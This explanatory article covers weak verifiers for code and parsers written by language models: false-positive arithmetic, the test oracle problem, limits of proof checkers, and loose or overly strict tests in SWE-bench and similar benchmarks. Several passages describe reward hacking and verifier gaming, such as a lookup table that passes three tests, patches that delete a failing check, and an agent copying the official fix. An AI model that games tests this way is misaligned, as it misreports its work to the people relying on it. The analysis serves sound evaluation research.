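# Weak verifiers and proxy gaming in code and parsers written by language models

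## What a verifier is and how it can be wrong

Programmers now get much of their code from language models, and few read all of it. Instead, they run the program on some test cases, confirm that its output has the expected format, or ask a second model to review it, and they use the program if it passes. A verifier is any such procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a program. The generator is the language model or agent that produces the program. An agent is a model that can run commands and edit files by itself over many steps. Nearly all verifiers in everyday use are weak, meaning they accept some wrong programs. Researchers also call a weak verifier an imperfect verifier or a weak oracle.

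The problem is older than language models, since people also write code that passes its tests and is wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that, for coding agents, the old intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one is reversing. Models now produce elaborate candidate programs easily, and reliably checking whether they work is the hard part.

### One function and three tests

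Suppose someone wants a function that reads a duration in hours and minutes, such as "1:30", and returns the total number of minutes. That description is the specification. The generator reads it and writes a program. The verifier then runs three tests: "1:30" should give 90, "0:45" should give 45, and "2:00" should give 120. If all three answers match, the program goes into use. Otherwise, the generator tries again, perhaps with the error message added to its input.

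Suppose a program reads the first character as the hours and the last two characters as the minutes. It passes all three tests, but given "10:15" it returns 75 instead of 615. This program is a false positive, meaning a wrong program that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct program that the verifier rejects. Every correct program would be a false negative here if someone had typed 200 as the expected answer for "2:00". The Qwen Team found similar errors in programming tasks built from real changes to open-source projects, where some tests required a typo in the output and others checked something unrelated to the task description.

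How much each error matters depends on what people do with the verdict. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, regard false negatives as the smaller problem for someone who can keep generating programs, because they will probably get another correct one. A false positive ends the search with a wrong program. When developers use the verdict as a reward in training, both errors are harmful, because a false positive reinforces wrong behavior and a false negative penalizes right behavior.

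### Counting errors in 100 programs

Let a generator write 100 programs for one task, and let someone who knows the truth sort them.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The false-positive rate, f, is the probability that the verifier accepts a program, given that the program is wrong. Here it is 7 out of 70, or 10%. Precision is the probability that a program is correct, given that the verifier accepted it. Here it is 30 out of 37, or about 81%. Someone using an accepted program cares about precision, which f alone does not determine.

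To see why, keep f at 10% and swap in a weaker generator that gets only 10 programs in 100 right. Nine of its 90 wrong programs pass, and precision falls to 10 out of 19, about 53%. With a generator that gets 90 right, one wrong program passes and precision is 90 out of 91, about 99%. In general, if p is the share of programs that are correct and a is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts (100% in the table), then

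precision = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f).

When a developer reports that a test suite catches 90% of wrong programs, the user still needs to know what share of the programs that pass are correct.

The value of f also depends on which wrong programs the generator tends to write. If its failures are mostly programs that crash, three tests catch nearly all of them, but the same tests catch few if the generator usually handles ordinary cases correctly and fails on rare ones. The "false positive rate" that Stroebl and colleagues plot is not f as defined here, because it rises with the number of attempts.

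Coverage is the probability that at least one of N sampled programs is correct. If each program independently has a 30% chance of being correct, five programs give coverage of 1 − 0.7⁵, about 83%, and ten give about 97%. High coverage is useful only with a way to pick out a correct program, which is the verifier's job. Software engineers also use "coverage" for the share of code or inputs that a test suite exercises, which is called test coverage.

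In practice nobody has a perfect sorter to fill in such a table, so experimenters use held-out tests, which they keep from the generator and use only to measure the result. Visible tests are those the generator can see or run while it works. Stroebl and colleagues did something similar with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then ran them on the much larger hidden suite of an extended version, HumanEval+. They assumed that any program that passed the full suite was correct. If that assumption fails, the true number of false positives is higher than they measured.

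### Who knows the right answer?

Each of the three tests above contains a fact that somebody had to know beforehand, for instance that "1:30" is 90 minutes. Such facts are trivial to supply for durations but often hard to supply for a parser, a program that turns raw text into structured data. To test a parser on ten thousand scanned invoices, someone has to know what each invoice contains, which is the information the parser is meant to extract.

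Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behavior. Elaine Weyuker wrote in 1982 about "non-testable" programs, for which no oracle exists or the right output is too hard to work out in practice. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, collected 694 publications on the problem and related topics from 1978 to 2012. They observe that researchers had put far more effort into generating test inputs automatically than into deciding whether the outputs are right. A language model can now generate both test inputs and expected outputs, but those expected outputs are only as reliable as the model's understanding of the task.

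A tester can find some faults without knowing the correct answer. Some, such as a crash, are wrong under almost any specification, and Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. A tester can also check a relation between outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, adding one hour to any duration should add 60 to the result. The faulty program above returns 555 for "9:15" and 75 for "10:15", so this check exposes the fault without anyone working out either answer. But a program that wrongly adds 7 to every result would pass the same check. When these methods are not enough, the tester must rely on a person, who may know expectations and conventions that no document contains.

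Barr and colleagues also give the ideal a name. The ground truth is a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, and they concede that outside the most trivial cases nobody can know it. An actual oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right by the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Both properties concern the behavior under test. A suite with three sound tests can therefore still pass a wrong program, because the error may lie on an input that no test includes. (In work on language models, "oracle verifier" has a stricter meaning: a verifier with no false positives at all.)

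A perfect general verifier is impossible, even with a complete and unambiguous specification. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Normally some programs meet a specification and others don't, so any automatic verifier for arbitrary programs must sometimes accept a wrong program, reject a correct one or fail to answer.

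### What a proof settles

Proof checkers avoid false positives by taking the second and third of these options. The generator must supply both a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification, and the checker only confirms that each step of the proof follows. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checker rejects a correct program that lacks an acceptable proof, a limitation many users will tolerate. Stroebl and colleagues list twenty papers that pair language models with verifiers. All eight papers with an oracle verifier used a proof checker on mathematics, and every paper on coding used a verifier that can accept wrong answers.

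A proof checker is software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026, with a short spike of discoveries in the checkers for Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Lean's developers encouraged more independent checkers, and there were 36 by December. Breitner built one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Independent checkers were ready when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) records that several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted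 it.

A proof checker cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one that people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. This mistake is relatively harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because the checker can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

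A valid proof can also prove a lesser theorem than the one of interest. Xena found that of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and some of the code covers only intermediate results. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly that statement. Even the strictest check in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* depends on the trusted statement being free of human error.

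Ordinary software rarely has a vetted specification already available in a library. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a "provably correct" function named inc, for increment, that subtracts one. Its declared type requires only that it take an integer and return an integer, which it does. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three larger systems with machine-checked proofs. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the code that connects the verified part to everything around it, and none was in the proved protocols.

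### Verifiers in order of what they miss

The duration function can serve to compare the common verifiers, roughly from the one that misses most to the one that misses least.

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| It compiles | The code is well formed | One that crashes on its first input |
| It runs | No crash on the inputs tried | One that returns 0 every time |
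| Its output looks right | The result is a whole number, not negative | One that ignores the hours and returns 30 for "1:30" |
| It passes examples | Right answers on three inputs | One that reads only the first digit of the hours |
| It passes a large suite | Right answers on hundreds of inputs, with up to 99 hours | One that reads only the first two digits |
| A model approves it | A reviewing model found no fault | One with a comment that wrongly assures the reviewer that hours never exceed 9 |
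| It is proved against a formal specification | The program satisfies the formal statement on every input the statement includes | One that mishandles "1:75", if the statement leaves such inputs out |

A verifier that looks only at surface features of the result, as in the third row, is a plausibility check. This is often the strictest test applied to a parser's output, for example "not empty" or "five fields per row".

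The reviewing model's place is debatable because it may catch the trouble with two-digit hours when no test includes them, but it may also approve a program that would have failed the simplest test. The Qwen Team describes this as a trade-off. Unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single pieces of code, take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges also take few resources and check more of it, but a generator that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. Expert human review is hard to game and covers more of what the user wants, but it is too slow to use at scale.

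### Accident, selection and optimization

Weak verifiers do harm by accident, by selection and by optimization, and the arithmetic differs in each case.

A wrong program can pass the tests by accident, even when there is no pressure. The generator tried to write the duration function but made a mistake about two-digit hours, and the tests happened not to include any. Seven of the 70 wrong programs in the table passed this way.

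Selecting the programs that pass the tests concentrates the errors that the tests miss. Before testing, one wrong program in ten had such an error, whereas every wrong program that passes has one. Running the same tests again therefore yields no new information. Drawing new programs from the same generator until one passes still leaves the chance that it is correct at 81%.

If developers train the generator with the verdict as the reward, or have it revise each program until the tests pass, passing programs become more common, whether or not they are correct. A wrong program could pass by using a lookup table that returns 90 for "1:30", 45 for "0:45", 120 for "2:00" and nothing useful for any other input. Say the generator still writes 30 correct programs in 100, but 35 of its 70 wrong ones now pass, up from 7. The number of accepted programs rises from 37 to 65, while f rises from 10% to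 50% and precision drops from 81% to 46%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see a large improvement, even though the generator is no better at the task.

The verdict in this example is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what people want. A Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the widening of the gap between a proxy and the real goal as the proxy is optimized. Gaming the verifier means getting accepted by a method that doesn't do the task, as the lookup table does. Researchers call this reward hacking when the verdict is used as a training reward, and often in evaluations too. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests, but in reward hacking the agent actively exploits an opening, for example by finding the official fix on the internet and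 copying it.

Under accident and selection, a team can measure f once by having experts examine a sample of wrong programs, and can rely on the result as long as the generator, the tests and the kind of task stay the same. Under optimization, the generator keeps changing and nothing in the reward keeps f low, so the team has to measure it again.

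## How wrong code passes a test suite

### Program repair before language models

Researchers who built automatic repair tools ran into weak test suites long before language models wrote much code. A repair tool starts with a program that has a known bug and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of it. It makes small changes to the program, runs the suite after each one, and reports a change as a patch if every test passes. GenProg, the best known of these tools, deleted statements or copied statements from elsewhere in the same program, then made new candidates from those that passed the most tests. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

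In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the reported patches, ran the patched programs on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They did the same for two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

| Tool | Patches examined | Right output on every test input | Of these, same effect as one deletion | Correct |
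|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches gave a wrong output on at least one input in the test suite that had accepted them. The main cause was test scripts that did not check the output. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 passed this plausibility check with wrong output. For PHP, GenProg ran the test script on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that broke PHP could also crash the test script. GenProg's check counted some of those crashes as passes.

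That left 110 GenProg patches that actually passed, of which five (under 5%) were correct. Almost all of the 110 amounted to deleting code or inserting a single statement that returns or exits early. Typically only one test exercised the faulty feature, so a patch that removed the feature also removed the failure. One libtiff bug was in a check for integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the memory set aside for it. The suite tested a case where the check reported an overflow by mistake, but no case with a real overflow, so the patches passed by removing the check. This reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

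Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three earlier tools. Qi and colleagues also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests eliminated the wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones, perhaps because its search space contained so few.

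*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, reported a more controlled experiment the same year. They collected 998 buggy versions of six short C programs, submitted by students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other from a correct solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) used the instructor's tests to make repairs, and the other suite was held out to check them. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, a term from machine learning for fitting the examples better than the rule behind them. If a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break something than to fix it.

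One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers, and it failed when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. This time GenProg worked with the six generated tests. The patched program contained, near the top, the line

```c
if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

Only one of the six tests, the one with 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first. The median in that test is the third number, so the patched program passes all six. Given 8, 6 and 2, however, it returns 2 instead of 6. The student's buggy version passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passes five.

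The students overfitted too. Their own fixes did slightly better on held-out tests than the tools' patches, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Routes past an honest test

Language models write correct patches far more often than GenProg did, yet their mistakes still get past tests in similar ways. An input that no test includes is the simplest, as with the two-digit hours in the duration function. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django, a Python framework for websites. The task was to change how Django hands a database password to another program, and one agent wrote:

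```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The other program receives the password as an environment variable, which must be text, so Django's developers wrote `str(passwd)` to convert numbers to text. The only password in the original test is "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail when the password is stored as a number.

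A test can also run the faulty code and miss the fault because its assertion (the line that states what must be true) checks too little. Test coverage does not reveal this, since a suite that runs every line of a program without checking any result still has 100% coverage. The libtiff scripts were an extreme case. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder one, in which a recent agent had to write seven tests in an existing file but put them in a new one. All seven ran successfully, and the grader gave full credit. Luo and colleagues count this as an unearned pass but not as reward hacking, which they say requires evidence that the agent bypassed or misrepresented something, that it did so knowingly, and that this was connected to the grade.

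Ambiguity in the specification is harder to deal with, because more tests help only after someone has decided what the correct behavior is. The description of the duration function doesn't define what "1:75" means. One program returns 135 and another reports an error, and both pass all the tests. Whether either is a false positive depends on what the user wants, and the user may never have thought about it. Ambiguity also causes false negatives when the tests enforce one reading and the program follows another, equally reasonable one.

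Test inputs are usually small, which hides slow code. Suppose a function looks for duplicates in a list by comparing every pair of items. Ten items need 45 comparisons, and the test finishes at once. A million items need about 500 billion, which takes well over an hour at 100 million comparisons a second.

Finally, some properties have no tests at all. Security is the most serious of them. Consider a function that returns a file from a website's upload folder:

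```python
def read_upload(name):
    with open("uploads/" + name) as f:
        return f.read()
```

Code that serves files from a folder can work for every ordinary file name, and so pass any test that someone would write to see whether it works, but still give a visitor who asks for `../passwords.txt` a file from outside the folder.

### More tests, lower scores

Two early studies of language models measured how much thin test suites had inflated the results. The models are long obsolete, but the study designs are still instructive.

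In its 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, DeepMind audited solutions to sets of problems, including CodeContests, which it had built itself. For each set, the team picked 50 problems that a model had solved according to the tests and examined one passing solution to each by hand.

| Problem set | Tests per problem | Passing solutions that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
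| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The AlphaCode team calls the third column a false positive rate, but it is 1 minus precision, not f.

To get more tests, the team randomly altered existing inputs, for instance by changing numbers or swapping characters, and ran 30 correct solutions on each new input. If all 30 agreed, their answer became the expected output. The team also dropped problems that still had too few tests, so the added tests alone don't explain the fall from 62% to 4%. Even with some 200 tests per problem, 42% of the passing solutions still gave right answers too slowly. This makes sense because a randomly altered copy of a small input is still small, and slow code can finish small inputs in time.

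In 2023 Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which adds tests to HumanEval to make HumanEval+. Stroebl and colleagues later used HumanEval+ as their hidden tests. ChatGPT wrote some initial inputs, a program mutated them into many more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. Across 26 models, the largest drop in scores was between 19% and 29%, depending on how many attempts were allowed. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 official reference solutions.

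One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's solution was equivalent to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function's last line puts the sorted elements back into a set, and Python sets do not keep their elements in order. A few small numbers often come out sorted by luck, as they did in all of the original tests. But when both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6].

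### Patches for whole repositories

Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives an agent the code of an open-source Python project and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request from the project's history. The agent writes a patch, and the grader runs tests from the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers screened in 2024. Yu and colleagues point out that the developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular patch. The developers had no reason to anticipate every wrong patch an agent might write.

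The grader also runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so it skips most of each project's existing tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on passing patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' success rates by 4.5 percentage points.

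Next, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' patch, or the reverse. The model found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behavior is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 22 certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, and that the weaknesses together inflate success rates by a little over six percentage points.

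One of the wrong patches closely resembles GenProg's deletions. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips that check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the error but also allows points with imaginary coordinates.

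Other teams have published quite different figures. In the 2024 study SWE-bench+, Aleithan and colleagues judged 31% of one agent's passing patches suspect because of weak tests. They also found a problem unrelated to weak tests. In 32.67% of successful cases, the issue or its comments contained the solution or pointed directly to it, according to *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025). UTBoost, a 2025 method that uses a language model to add tests, exposed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. On SWE-bench Verified, though, it strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks.

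Yu and colleagues searched more thoroughly and strengthened half of them. Their method first finds the lines of code that affect or depend on the developers' fix, and has a language model write tests for any of those lines that existing tests do not run. Then a model writes deliberately faulty versions of the fix that still pass the tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the developers' fix, and if they decide it does, a model writes a test that rejects it.

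The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. UTBoost's tests had lowered the same agent's score by one percentage point.

If the new verdicts are right, we can roughly estimate f from them. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts. The original tests accepted 11,041, of which 8,857 also passed the new tests. The other 6,143 of the 15,000 attempts were wrong, and the original tests accepted 2,184 of them, so f is about 36% and precision is 80%. In the earlier example of 100 programs, precision was about the same even though f was only 10%, because only 30% of those programs were correct, compared with 59% of the attempts here.

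The 20% figure could be too high, because tests written by a language model that has seen the developers' fix may reject correct patches that work differently. To reduce this risk, Yu and colleagues look for tests that depend on incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message, and have a model loosen them. The 11% figure from Wang and colleagues covers older agents and is based on errors that people confirmed. Both studies are consistent with 10% to 20% of the patches being wrong, but neither method can find every error.

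Harder tasks do not seem to come with better tests. SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark with larger changes in several programming languages, and agents at the time solved far fewer of its tasks. Yu and colleagues examined a sample of these tasks and could strengthen the tests for about the same share.

### Tests that reject correct work

The same benchmarks also reject correct patches. This was one of two reasons why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and neither reason was that the tests were too loose. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of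 the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that was not in the description. For example, the tests for one task import a new function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so many valid solutions fail.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the benchmark's problems and solutions in training. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. A model that remembers the original fix also knows which name the tests expect, so it can pass where an equally capable model without that memory would fail.

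An audit of this kind provides little evidence about loose tests, because it covers only tasks that a model often failed. Loose tests show up among the tasks that models pass, which Yu and colleagues examined.

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and this time it counts loose tests separately. Loose tests were the main fault chosen by the most human reviewers in 9.4% of all tasks. A review by AI agents, with a final human decision, found loose tests to be the main fault in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed loose tests in the rest.

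In May 2026, VentureBeat reported on another audit of SWE-bench Pro, by Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge the patches. According to this judge, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The 8.5% may be a share of all patches rather than of the wrong ones, in which case it understates f.

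Tests can reject correct code and accept wrong code, and in a benchmark score these two errors can cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and the tests reject 15 of these and accept 15 of the 40 wrong ones. The score is 60%, which is the true share of correct patches, but a quarter of the accepted patches are wrong. That is a problem for anyone who installs the accepted patches, though it might not matter to someone comparing models.

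### What maintainers would merge

A project may not want a patch even if it is correct. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (both 2025). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, whether the main reason was that it did not work, broke other code or was of poor quality.

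Maintainers do not always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divides each model's merge rate by this figure, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

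Of the half of passing patches that the maintainers rejected, some failed to solve the issue or broke other code, and these are false positives in the ordinary sense. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which no test checks. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the problems, and it warns that newer models may do better. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so they may have missed some errors.

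METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have overly strict tests.

### Working code that is not secure

Most functional tests would accept the `read_upload` function above. To find out how common such code is, researchers have to test the same program for both function and vulnerabilities. In BaxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, models write the server side of small web applications. BaxBench runs functional tests on the programs and then attacks the ones that pass. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the tasks functionally right. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's functionally correct programs.

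The gap was wider in larger projects. SusVibes, which Zhao and colleagues published in December 2025, consists of 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent adds each feature to the existing code, and separate tests check whether it works and whether it is secure. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 61% of the tasks, but solutions that were also secure for only 10.5%. About five in six of the solutions that passed the functional tests therefore contained a vulnerability.

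That proportion does not apply to everyday code, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. Newer models may also write safer code than those of 2025. However, the agents still produced insecure code even when the request included hints about the likely vulnerability.

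## Why generated parsers pass loose checks

A parser's mistakes are often silent, because the table it produces has the same shape whether or not its values are right. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes how this happens with logs, the records that programs keep of what they do. Code that finds a value by its position in the line, or by splitting the line at a separator, returns a wrong value without an error when the layout changes. Lines in a format the programmer did not anticipate are dropped from the result.

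Developers rarely have a correct table to compare the output against, so they rely on plausibility checks. A wrong parser can pass several of these checks at once.

### A thousand rows and forty commas

Take a file of 1,000 payments, in which each row has an id, a name, a city, a date and an amount:

```
16,Omar Haddad,Lyon,03/05/2026,75.00
17,"Lee, Ann",Oslo,03/05/2026,120.00
```

The quotation marks show that the comma in row 17 belongs to the name. Forty rows have a name like this. Suppose a generator writes

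```python
def parse(text):
    return [line.split(",")[:5] for line in text.splitlines()]
```

This function cuts row 17 into six parts and keeps the first five. The name becomes `"Lee`, the city becomes ` Ann"`, the date becomes Oslo, and the amount becomes 03/05/2026. Every row still has five non-empty fields, so a verifier that checks only for this accepts the parser.

If the developer also requires the amount to be a number, the parser fails on 40 rows. The right fix is to handle the quotation marks correctly, as Python's `csv` module does. But a parser that discards every row without a numeric amount also passes, returning only 960 rows. Its code looks reasonable because programmers often skip malformed rows on purpose. If the developer then requires 1,000 rows, a parser that enters 0 for any amount it cannot read will pass, and 40 customers will appear to have paid nothing.

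Checking against a known total would catch a parser that drops rows or enters zeros for their amounts. Suppose a bank statement lists total payments of 100,000.00, of which 4,000.00 comes from 40 rows that the parser mishandles. With either error, the parser's total is 96,000.00. The statement's total is useful because it comes from outside the parser, but it checks only the amount column. A parser that splits each row and keeps the first four parts and the last one gets every amount right, but still gives Oslo as the date in row 17.

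A round trip also catches that mistake. A second program writes the parsed rows back out as a file. When the developer compares this file with the original, they see that row 17 has lost its date.

| What the parser does with the 40 rows | Five non-empty fields | Numeric amount | 1,000 rows | Known total | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first five parts | passes | fails | passes | fails | fails |
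| Drops the rows | passes | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Enters 0 as the amount | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Keeps the first four parts and the last | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

The round-trip check depends on the program that writes the file. If that program only joins the parts with commas, and the parser keeps all six parts, every row comes back unchanged with its columns still split wrongly. Both programs can also make the same mistake. In a file with American dates, 03/05/2026 is March 5. A parser could read it as May 3, and a writing program that also puts the day first would print 03/05/2026 again. If the file covers only March 1 to 12, every check in the table would pass. An exact comparison can also reject a correct parser, such as one that stores 120.00 as the number 120.

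### How many rows to read

Someone who reads only some of the rows, as many people would, can easily miss the defect. The 40 bad rows are 4% of the file, so the chance that 20 random rows are all fine is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. Getting the chance of missing the defect under 5% takes 74 rows (71 if no row comes up twice). In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the defect rate, so finding a defect that affects one row in 1,000 of a large file takes about 3,000 rows.

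This arithmetic requires a random sample. People tend to look at the first 20 rows, which will always be fine if the names with commas belong to companies added at the end. A stray quotation mark is easy to notice in the output, but a payment of 0 may look normal, so the reader also has to compare each row with the original file. The sample has to come from the input because dropped rows never appear in the output.

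### Templates that match too much or too little

Researchers have studied parser errors most closely in logs. A program writes a log message by filling values into a fixed phrase. A log parser is meant to recover that phrase as a template, with `<*>` in place of each value. For example, "Process apache2 terminated with exit code 1" comes from `Process <*> terminated with exit code <*>`.

*Small Is Beautiful* (Wang and Huo, 2026) distinguishes two ways a template can match its message and still be wrong. An over-specific template treats a value as part of the fixed text. For example, `Process apache2 terminated with exit code <*>` will not match a message about any other process. An over-general template treats part of the fixed text as a value. `Database connection <*>`, generated for "Database connection failed", would also match a message that the connection had succeeded.

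An obvious plausibility check is whether every line in the log matches some template. The single template `<*>` passes this check but extracts nothing. A list of templates that copies every line of the sample word for word also passes, but it will fail on the next day's log.

Over-general templates can hide the events that people keep logs for. *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021) gives the example of "machine check enable", a normal message, and "machine check interrupt", which indicates a fault. A parser merged both into `machine check *`, so a program that looks for faults by template cannot tell them apart.

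### What the accuracy scores reward

Even when researchers have the correct templates, a parser's score depends heavily on the metric. Group accuracy is the share of messages that the parser groups with all the other messages of the same kind and no others. Parsing accuracy is the share of messages whose template is exactly right. Both metrics count messages, not templates, and in most logs a few kinds of message make up nearly all the entries. *A Large-Scale Evaluation for Log Parsing Techniques* (2023) points out that if 1% of the templates account for 95% of the messages, a parser can score 0.95 by getting only those templates right.

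Suppose a log has 10,000 messages and 100 true templates. One template, a routine status report, accounts for 9,500 messages, and the other 99 account for the remaining 500. Two parsers both get the status report right, but one uses `<*>` as the template for the other 500 messages, while the other copies each of them word for word. Both parsers score 95% on group accuracy, and also on parsing accuracy if each of the 500 messages contains a value.

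Template-level scores count each template once, however many messages it has. They use F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the parser's templates that are right and the share of the true templates that it found. The parser with `<*>` has one right template out of two and found one of 100, so its F1 is about 2%. The copying parser has one right template out of 501, so its F1 is about 0.3%.

Gaps this large occur with real parsers. Wang and Huo tested Drain, a widely used log parser that does not use a language model, on a health app's log. Its group accuracy was 86%, but its template-level F1 for grouping was 1%.

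*UniParser* (2022) notes that group accuracy can also be perfect when the templates are wrong. If apache2 is the only process that terminates in the sample, the over-specific template still groups the messages correctly. An over-general template lowers group accuracy only if it merges two kinds of message that both occur. Wang and Huo tested a version of LILAC, a parser that used GPT-3.5, on the log of OpenStack, a cloud computing system. It grouped every message correctly but gave the exact template for only 48.5% of them.

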